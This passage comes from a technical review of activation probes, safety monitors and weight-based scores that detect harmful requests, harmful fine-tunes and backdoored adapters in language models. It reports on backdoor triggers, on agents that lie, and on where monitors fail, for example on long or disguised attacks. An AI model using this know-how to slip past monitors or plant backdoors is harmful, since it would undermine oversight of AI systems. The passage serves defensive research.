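*Lagged Coupling* tracked readability and control through the training of the Pythia base models, using six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks were contrasts between answer formats, some with distracting cues or a learned bias towards the wrong answer. At each point, the study trained a logistic probe to predict the target from the activations. It then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer, with random directions of the same size at the same layer as controls.

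The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering had no effect beyond that of random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step. In four others, steering towards the correct answer made the model less likely to give it.

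The only success came from the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would cross the significance threshold by chance, so this one is weak evidence. The four backfires are harder to attribute to chance because they all occurred in the first 2,000 steps.

Making the edits stronger made no difference, which counts against the explanation that they were too weak. No effect in the study was larger than 0.016, which would change the odds between the correct answer and its closest rival by less than 2 per cent. But the null results are less certain for the two largest models, where a typical random edit had an effect of about 0.03, so the experiment could have missed real effects of that size.

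The results are strong evidence that a property can be readable in a model without giving control over the model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about harmfulness directions in chat models, because the Pythia models have no safety training and the tasks did not involve harm. Intervening on refusal directions in finished chat models often does change behaviour.

### Testing a ranking of parameters

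Researchers can test a parameter score by changing the highest-ranked parameters and checking whether the effect differs from changing the same number of randomly chosen ones. Qi and colleagues did this with Expected Safety Impact (ESI), which estimates how much a typical change to a parameter would alter a judge's safety rating. They computed the ranking on AdvBench prompts and tested it on two other datasets. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that each model complied with after the team added noise to 1 per cent of its parameters.

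| Model | Unchanged | Random parameters | Best older score | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 24.2 |

ESI also had the largest effect on both datasets at every other fraction, from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The ranking therefore contains information about which parameters affect safe behaviour, and the results with random parameters show that adding noise on this scale to arbitrary parameters does not have the same effect.

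The comparison with older scores is less fair, because the experiment closely matches what ESI estimates. A test based on deletion might have favoured SNIP more.

Random parameters are also a weak control, because many of them may matter little for any task. A stricter control would damage the parameters that matter most for ordinary tasks. If that increased compliance just as much, the ranking might mainly identify parameters that are important in general.

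### Importance is not representation

Cutting the wire to a fire alarm's bell silences the alarm, but the wire doesn't detect smoke. In the same way, a parameter can be essential to refusal without helping the model recognise harm. At least three kinds of parameter could produce a large effect in the noise test:

| What the damaged parameters do | Refusals | Judgments of harm | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
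| Help the model recognise harm | Fewer | Worse | Little change |
| Turn recognition into refusal | Fewer | Little change | Little change |
| Help the model process any request | Fewer | Worse | Worse |

Counting how often a model complies with harmful requests fills in only the refusal column. Researchers could fill in the others by giving the damaged model ordinary tasks and asking it to judge whether requests are harmful, as in the reply inversion task.

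*SafeDepth* provides evidence that recognition can occur without refusal. In some cases, a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a prompt as harmful, but running or skipping a single later layer determined whether the model refused. Damage to that layer's parameters could stop a refusal without affecting the earlier recognition.

Even if damaging the parameters made the model worse at judging harm, that would not show that they represent harmfulness, because they might only carry a signal that the model computes elsewhere. In models that use all their parameters for every token, Qi and colleagues found that many of the highest-ranked parameters were in the attention value matrices of the middle layers. These matrices help determine what information passes from one token to another, so damaging them could interrupt such a signal.

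## Detecting harmful requests at a working threshold

A monitor can be useful even if the model never uses the signal that the monitor reads, but it needs a threshold. A monitor with a high AUROC can still detect harmful requests poorly at low false positive rates, which are the rates that matter in practice because harmful requests are rare.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 0.9 per cent. In general,

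$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If the classifier still catches 90 per cent of harmful requests, precision changes with the false positive rate as follows:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
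|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

With a real score, a stricter threshold would also miss more of the harmful requests.

Whether 0.9 per cent is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Blocking 10,000 harmless requests to stop 90 harmful ones would be hard to justify, but sending 1 per cent of traffic to a slower, more careful classifier might add little computation.

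Confirming a very low false positive rate takes many harmless requests. If a classifier flags none of $n$ harmless requests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent therefore takes about 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. With the 750 harmless requests in Llorente-Saguer's test set, even a perfect result would only show that the rate is below 0.4 per cent.

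### Results that change with the test set

Many studies report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. Like precision, F1 depends on how common harmful requests are. The classifier in the example would have an F1 of 94 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but only 1.8 per cent on the million requests.

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three benchmarks. F1 was 99.1 per cent on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. The researchers used only WildJailbreak's plain prompts, leaving out the adversarial ones, so the best result came from the easiest version of that benchmark. The benchmarks also measure different things, since BeaverTails labels question-and-answer pairs by whether the answer is harmful, while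 the AEGIS comparison concerns prompts.

The probes did about as well as WildGuard, a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 84.4 on BeaverTails and 81.9 on AEGIS. But Khatri and colleagues took WildGuard's scores from other papers, and their own probes had the advantage of training on data from the same benchmarks. They conclude that safety information is linearly separable in the activations. Their experiment can't show this because each probe was a six-layer neural network.

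A threshold chosen on one dataset may also fail on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, the same threshold caught only 19–34 per cent of the toxic prompts, because they received lower scores. Changing the model can have a similar effect. The probes kept a similar AUROC on later versions of the same models. But on versions trained on a reasoning model's outputs, they flagged 38–68 per cent of harmless but alarming prompts at the default threshold, up from 29–42 per cent.

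### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study from January 2026, tested how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a hard case because security professionals ask similar questions for legitimate reasons, and false blocking was also the main problem on the matched pairs described earlier. The probes read activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and tested them on several kinds of input that differed from the training data:

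- very long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by placing an ordinary or harmful request among large amounts of code
- conversations that become malicious only over several turns
- known jailbreak techniques applied to harmful requests
- stories written by Gemini 2.5 Pro to disguise an attack
- ordinary traffic from a different Google product

The simplest designs failed on the long prompts. If 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000 each score 5 and all the others score −1, the mean score is almost −1. Taking the maximum finds the harmful tokens, but it also gives longer harmless prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate windows of ten tokens. If each window had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, 59 per cent of harmless prompts of that length would trigger a false alarm.

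The researchers chose a compromise design that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. The table compares this probe with three others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify each request.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
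|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The selected probe nearly matched that result with no long prompts in its training data. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found another probe that did about as well and also relied on maxima.

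No classifier was best on every measure. The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash and flagged fewer legitimate security questions (6.7 per cent against 14.1). But it missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash, and 26 per cent of the attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14 per cent for Flash.

The researchers compared classifiers by a weighted test error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. The test error was 2.04 per cent for Flash, 2.64 for the selected probe and 6.18 for the linear probe. These numbers look small partly because of the weights, which would give a classifier that never flagged anything a test error of only 8.8 per cent.

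The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, which makes it a good first stage in a cascade, where it decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8 per cent of requests to Flash gave a lower test error than either classifier alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did slightly better than Flash. The error bars overlapped for most of these comparisons.

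These findings informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The test results suggest why a second stage is useful. If the selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of harmless requests and caught 91 per cent of attacks in the million-request example, it would raise about 7,000 false alarms and catch 91 attacks, a precision of 1.3 per cent.

### Requiring more than one suspicious passage

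The vocabulary of long conversations can also cause false alarms, as when a biologist discusses toxins. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (April 2026) tried to make streaming probes, which score a text while the model is writing it, less sensitive to isolated technical terms. Its exchanges about biological and chemical weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens.

The method averages the token scores within every run of 16 tokens. During training, it scores the whole exchange by averaging the eight highest-scoring runs. Suppose a harmless exchange has one run that scores 6 and seven that score 0, while a harmful exchange has eight that score 3. Taking the maximum would give the harmless exchange the higher score, 6 against 3, whereas averaging the eight runs gives the harmful one the higher score, 3 against 0.75. Training also penalises uneven scores among the suspicious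 parts of harmless exchanges.

However, this requirement doesn't guarantee that several separate parts of a conversation support the alarm. A 16-token run ends at every token, so neighbouring runs share 15 tokens, and the top eight runs can all come from a single 23-token passage.

At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the method raised detection by about 36 per cent over earlier streaming probes. AUROC rose only from 0.974 to about 0.982, so a small difference in ranking again accompanied a large one in detection. The benefit of each component was less certain. In the chemical tests on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the top eight runs and adding the penalty raised a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates from 78.9 to 81.7 per cent, but the new method's standard deviation was 2.6 points. The gain on Qwen3-8B was similar, from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of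 only 0.3 points.

The probes still had trouble with long expert conversations, where technical discussion can look like malicious planning. The study also didn't include attackers who knew about the probes and tried to evade them. Any internal score may lose its validity once developers train a model against it or attackers search for requests it misses.

### What a probe adds to a text classifier

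Psychologists say that a test has incremental validity if adding it to existing tests improves a prediction. For a probe, this means comparing a text classifier alone with the same classifier combined with the probe, on requests that are new to both.

The gain depends on how strongly the two scores correlate. Let $r_t$ be the correlation between the text score and the true label, $r_p$ the correlation between the probe score and the label, and $r_{tp}$ the correlation between the two scores. In a linear regression, adding the probe increases the share of variation explained by

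$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_p - r_t\,r_{tp})^2}{1-r_{tp}^2}$$

Suppose the text score correlates 0.6 with the label and the probe score 0.5. The text score alone explains 36 per cent of the variation in the label. Adding the probe score explains another 8 percentage points if the two scores correlate at 0.4, but almost nothing more if they correlate at 0.83.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) defines what a probe adds as its accuracy minus that of the strongest text baseline. A developer can use this difference to judge whether replacing the text classifier with the probe would improve accuracy. It is not enough to judge whether to use both, because a less accurate probe can still improve a combined system if it makes different mistakes from the text classifier.

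The text classifier also needs the same training data as the probe. Researchers often compare a trained probe with a language model that has only been given instructions, so the probe may perform better because of its training. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) addresses this by training a word-count classifier on the same labelled examples as its probe.

The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from comparisons with simple text classifiers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports that detecting toxicity and jailbreaks from word patterns alone gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98, which leaves little room for a probe to do better in those tests. By contrast, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained probes to find unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29 to 81 per cent of these items, while word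 and character features caught 7 to 56 per cent. The probes' lead was at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) used a supervised text classifier as a baseline for forecasting whether AI agents would lie. Over 959 episodes, including 65 lies, an ensemble of internal readouts scored 0.851 and the text classifier scored 0.816. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so it is unclear whether the internal scores were better. In the development data, the text classifier did better for one model, scoring 0.90 against 0.84.

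The best evidence that probes add something to text classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers made by fine-tuning smaller language models. It tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe was nearly as good as the larger text classifier, and combining the two worked much better than using either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped less. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's were.

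The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to activations, because the probe used Sonnet 4's processing while the text classifiers were built from smaller models. A text classifier built from Sonnet 4 might have provided the same gain, but it would have needed far more compute. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination using the test data, though this probably mattered little, since equal weights were close to optimal.

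Probes should have a clearer advantage when the guarded model can understand a text that the classifier can't. *Segment-Level Coherence* tested a probe on requests written in five ciphers. Before Llama-3.1-8B had learned the ciphers, the probe's AUROC was about 0.60. After the model was fine-tuned to read them, the same probe reached up to 0.989 without retraining. A text classifier that hadn't learned the ciphers would have only scrambled characters to work with.

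A probe that adds no information can still be worth using because it takes little compute, but its efficiency is not evidence that it measures something absent from the text.

### Internal scores in laboratories' safety reports

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues tested their cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a text classifier, and the final score combined the probe's score with the classifier's. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, which would be 500 in the million-request example. At least 400 of those would be harmless.

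They contrast this rate with the 0.38 per cent reported for Anthropic's first text-based system, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes as an increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the probe, because a later cascade with no probe already had a lower refusal rate than the new system:

| | Text-only cascade | Cascade with a probe |
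|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, with an earlier text-based system at 100 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Production traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Serious vulnerabilities found | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The saving in compute is clear. The difference in vulnerabilities could easily be chance, because at the text-only system's rate, testers would expect to find fewer than two in 198,000 attempts. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is a reason to send whatever it flags to a second stage.

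Anthropic also uses internal scores as evidence about how its models behave. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words, and probes for emotion concepts. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, describes sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "security bypass" and "strategic manipulation". For the alignment assessment of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic "experimented with" several interpretability methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and attribution graphs, which map how internal features influence one another and the output.

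The validation for Mythos Preview includes causal tests. Anthropic's researchers used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's actions, and ran experiments that inhibited its internal representations of evaluation awareness. These tests can support a claim that a feature affects behaviour, but they don't establish how often the "security bypass" feature is active when the model isn't bypassing security. To use the feature to detect security bypasses, researchers would also need to measure that false positive rate on ordinary transcripts and compare the feature with a monitor that reads the same transcripts.

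Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 as a whole. When classifiers detect cyber use, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations. Red-teamers inside and outside the company also tried to break the safeguards. These tests directly measure whether the protection works, but they don't show how much any one score contributes.

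## Predicting how a fine-tuned model will behave

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model wants to know whether it will behave harmfully before anyone sees it do so. The company could use an internal score for this if the score predicts how whole models behave.

Each model counts as a single observation, so a fair test of a score needs many models. Researchers have to settle the score's formula before they look at the outcomes, and they have to measure harmful behaviour with prompts and a judge that they didn't use to build the score. Small samples are a common problem. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

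The test also needs a quick behavioural baseline, because researchers can often just send the model some harmful requests instead of computing an internal score. Suppose the true compliance rates of a group of models average 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers send each model 50 harmful requests, the observed rates will have a typical sampling error of about 5.5 points and will correlate about 0.88 with the true rates. An internal score that correlates 0.7 with the true rates would predict them less well than this baseline. The baseline is much worse at detecting backdoors, because its requests are unlikely to contain the trigger.

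Most of these scores require the finished weights, so they can predict the results of safety tests but not the effects of training that hasn't happened yet. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) attempts the harder task of predicting misalignment before training starts, using the training data, the target model and the evaluation, and does significantly better than chance. Reading the training data is therefore a second baseline for these scores whenever the data are available.

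### The Overlap Score on seven datasets

The Overlap Score estimates how far a weight change moves a model in directions that strongly affect its safe replies. Springer and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, once by changing all the parameters and once with LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' replies to AdvBench's 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

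| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all parameters | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all parameters | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School maths | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
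| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When fine-tuning changed all the parameters, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to the openly harmful dataset's, and the three ordinary datasets scored substantially lower. Springer and colleagues graph these results but give no correlation coefficient. The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, which look harmless but which earlier researchers had picked as likely to weaken safety. These examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, yet their Overlap Scores were not clearly higher than the ordinary datasets'. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added noise, or that Alpaca's examples are too varied.

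That exception considerably weakens the case for the score. Someone who read the training data would probably have noticed the bad advice and the harmful answers but, like the score, missed the selected Alpaca examples. The ordinary datasets also differed in safety. Fine-tuning on school maths raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, closer to the figure for bad medical advice than to the one for dialogue summaries. The score was low for all three ordinary datasets, so it may separate kinds of data better than it predicts harm.

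For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so sensitivities calculated from the original model no longer apply. This seriously limits the score's use for screening shared models, since most people share fine-tunes as LoRA adapters.

The underlying theory also predicts how quickly safety declines. Under its assumptions, fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training loss bends its path towards them. Early in training, movement along those directions grows at least as fast as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The decline in safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. At exactly that rate, doubling the training time would make the decline 16 times as large. The experiments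 examined the Fisher matrix and the Overlap Score but did not measure this growth rate.

### Larger samples of fine-tuned models

Paul made and scored his adapters, then predicted, before testing their behaviour, that the spectral drift score would have a rank correlation of at least 0.60 with compliance on 330 harmful instructions. Across 24 adapters, the correlation was 0.72. But the healthy adapters all scored near 0.001 and the drifted ones near 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects which group an adapter belonged to, and thus whether it was trained by imitation or by DPO.

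The drifted adapters weren't equally harmful. Those trained on reversed harmlessness preferences complied with 26.6 per cent of the harmful instructions, compared with 11.2 per cent for the healthy adapters. Those trained on reversed helpfulness preferences had equally high drift scores but complied with only 15.3 per cent. The score detected changes in training, whether or not they made the adapters much more harmful.

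Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, ran a much larger test with four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each one, they trained reference models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. Let $\mu_C$ be the average weight change of the compliant models and $\mu_N$ the midpoint between the averages of the other two groups. They approximate the weight change of an unknown model as a mixture of the two, with non-negative coefficients, and use the harmful share as the score:

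$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

For example, coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9 give a score of 0.25. Across 760 fine-tuned models, the score closely tracked the share of harmful examples in the training data, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 in the four base models.

Their best control compares pairs of models trained on the same prompts in the same order, with the same seed and settings. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts, and the other learned to refuse them. The score separated the compliant models from the refusing ones with an AUROC of 0.988, so a difference in training settings can't explain the result. In the same test, the size of the update had an AUROC of 0.744, and spectral statistics like Paul's had an AUROC of 0.681.

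The activation-based detector from *CANARY* (2026) did no better than these, with an AUROC of 0.661 in the matched test by Bao and colleagues. *CANARY* reports that the detector's score stayed at chance for models fine-tuned on harmless or random text, which suggests that it responds specifically to harm. Bao and colleagues adapted all the rival methods themselves, and one scored 0.15, far below chance, so the comparison may understate how well these methods work.

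The matched control also leaves one confound, because the refusals came from fixed templates while the harmful answers were varied and detailed. A stricter control would use models trained on detailed but harmless answers to questions about the same dangerous topics.

To test whether the score predicts behaviour, Bao and colleagues attacked 300 checkpoints from 60 training runs with four jailbreak methods and used a separate classifier to judge the replies. They then recalculated the correlations after controlling for the type of training and how far it had progressed.

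| Base model | Correlation with successful attacks | After controlling for training type and stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Qwen | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Mistral | 0.72 | −0.18 |

Much of the predictive power therefore comes from identifying how a model was trained. This is useful to an auditor who doesn't know the training data, but much less useful for deciding which of two similarly trained models is more dangerous. In Mistral, the remaining relationship was slightly negative. The effective sample size is also smaller than 300, because each run supplied five checkpoints.

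The score failed on backdoors, which behavioural tests are also likely to miss. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic replies after a trigger word. When half the training examples contained the trigger, it produced toxic replies at least 99.7 per cent of the time, yet every backdoored test model scored below the clean ones. Adding backdoored models to the reference set raised the AUROC across all poisoning rates from 0.23 to 0.72.

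### Shifts along persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space for a character trait. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activations when a prompt tells it to display the trait with its activations when a prompt tells it to suppress the trait (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The best-known study of persona vectors is by Chen and colleagues (2025). *Where is the Mind?* reports that the vectors in that study predicted and controlled the personality changes produced by narrow fine-tuning.

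A simple forecasting score is the distance that fine-tuning moves the average activation along the vector $v$:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{v \cdot (\mu_{\text{after}} - \mu_{\text{before}})}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Because the vector comes from the original model, researchers can define the score before they see any fine-tuned models. Steering shows that a vector can change behaviour, but the score predicts behaviour only if models with larger shifts also show larger changes in the trait. A test of this will usually include some models trained on examples of the trait and others trained on ordinary data. The difference between those groups could produce a high correlation by itself, as it largely did for the drift score, so researchers also need to report correlations within each group.

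Using the score also assumes that the vector still represents the same trait after fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for this. It extracted vectors for four traits from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, and they still steered the finished chat model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit open-weight models and map their traits, but it leaves open whether the map still holds after fine-tuning.

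*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that fine-tuning moved activations in similar directions for training prompts and evaluation prompts. This might explain how a shift measured on one set of prompts could predict behaviour on another. But the relationship between activations before fine-tuning and alignment afterwards differed across most misaligned models, so a formula fitted to one model may not work for another.

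### What the backdoor detectors detect

The detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made no errors on new adapters in any of three model families, but each test included only 50 clean adapters. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the false positive rate is therefore about 6 per cent. At that rate, screening 100,000 clean adapters would produce about 6,000 false alarms. The clean test adapters also came from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters.

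Printing "HACKED" after a trigger isn't harmful in itself. The detector may have learned to recognise any update that links a rare cue to a fixed output, even a harmless one like adding a company's address whenever a user types its name. Running the detector on adapters with harmless hidden rules would test this.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* used closely matched recipes. All its main adapters had the same settings and the same limit of 200 training steps, and the poisoned ones differed in having a few extra examples, such as 25 added to 546. The perfect separation in Qwen 2.5 1.5B therefore probably reflects the backdoor. The score was the standard deviation of the update's norms across the model's components, and it did not carry over well to other settings:

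| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AUROC fell to 0.56 |
| LoRA rank 8 in place of 16, same threshold | No poisoned adapters caught |
| LoRA rank 32 in place of 16, same threshold | Every clean adapter flagged |

In the 7B model, the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. For Llama, other norm statistics separated the adapters perfectly. But with only six adapters, a random score would do the same at least one time in 20, and the study examined several statistics.

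A behavioural detector worked better across models. It added various phrases to the start of test prompts and looked for unusual changes in the answers. Its thresholds worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama without adjustment. In the original model, it caught 83 to 87 per cent of the poisoned adapters with no false positives, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger. The weight statistic, which the researchers had calibrated for that model, caught the rest. However, one of the behavioural detector's two statistics failed completely on a different kind of trigger.

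*SilentCall* (2026), which studies agents with hidden backdoors in how they call tools, tested whether training length affects how much a model's weight distribution changes during fine-tuning. In Qwen3-4B, the largest change was 2.2 times as big in poisoned models as in clean ones. Another 100 training steps increased the change in a clean model by only about 5 per cent, so training length doesn't explain the gap. The paper's detector still assumes that the defender knows the training recipe, and the study didn't test how much a wrong guess would matter.

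These detectors find updates that look unusual for a particular model and training recipe. That can reveal a backdoor, but it doesn't measure how harmful it is.

### Asking a language model to read the weight change

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) comes closer to a fair test than the other studies. Bulut fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 270M, to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the model write code that sent the request to a different host, for example one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

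A script converted each weight change into a page listing the words that the change affected most, without running any text through the model. GPT-6 Astra read the page, six example tasks and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It estimated the probability that the fine-tuned model did anything else relevant to security, and Bulut counted an estimate above 50 per cent as a flag. He chose the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set. Before the review, he checked each model's behaviour on 300 prompts and found that the backdoor worked in 47 of the 48 backdoored models.

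The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and correctly described the hidden change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, each with its own seed and training data, a false positive rate of 2.2 per cent. That rate is low, but if one update in 100 had this backdoor, only about 28 per cent of the flags would be correct.

Bulut then changed the evidence and the instructions separately:

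| Condition | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|
| Normal page and brief | 40 of 47 |
| Rows that show the backdoor removed | 0 of 47 |
| The same number of other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Brief permits the new host | 1 of 47 |

The verdicts therefore depended on the relevant evidence and on what the owner had asked for. The same change of host could be an attack or a planned move to a new server, but most weight-based scores can't take the owner's wishes into account. Another control used clean models that had seen ".invalid" addresses just as often in training, but only when the task asked for them. The reviewer flagged 5 of 640, but this is weaker evidence about the reviewer than it seems, because the pages for such models almost never listed ".invalid".

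Simpler methods did about as well. On the same pages, a short script that looked for new words in web addresses scored 88.8 per cent in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases it should flag and cases it should pass). The language model scored 92.8 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Bulut also compared the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models directly. Bulut ran both models on the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the words that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. This took 12 passes through the models and didn't use the trigger. Given this list instead of the weight page, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models.

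The gap was much larger for LoRA adapters, where the reviewer flagged 0 of 48 from the weights and 41 of 48 from the outputs. One of the weight page's two tables covers only the last layer's MLP, which these adapters don't change, so that table was empty. The weight method's success also depended on the kind of backdoor. It caught 14 of 16 models that used another new ending for the host, 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Bulut did not test attackers who knew the method.

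### Judging safety together with ability

Fine-tuning can also damage a model so badly that its replies stop making sense, and automated judges may count those replies as harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests. Some models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter also answered the harmful requests with single characters. The automated judge Llama Guard 3 rated many of these replies unsafe.

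Such errors can make an internal score seem to predict harm better than it does. A score that grows with the size of the update tends to be high for broken models, and their harmfulness ratings will also be high if the judge mistakes gibberish for harm. Paul excluded six broken adapters for this reason. Including them would have raised the correlation between score and harm from 0.72 to 0.84.

Removing the gibberish also raises the question of what to divide by. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests. Model A gives 30 harmful answers and 70 refusals, while model B gives 10 harmful answers and 90 gibberish responses.

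| How researchers count harm | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense counts as harmful | 30% | 100% |
| Coherent harmful answers, as a share of all replies | 30% | 10% |
| Coherent harmful answers, as a share of coherent replies | 30% | 100% |

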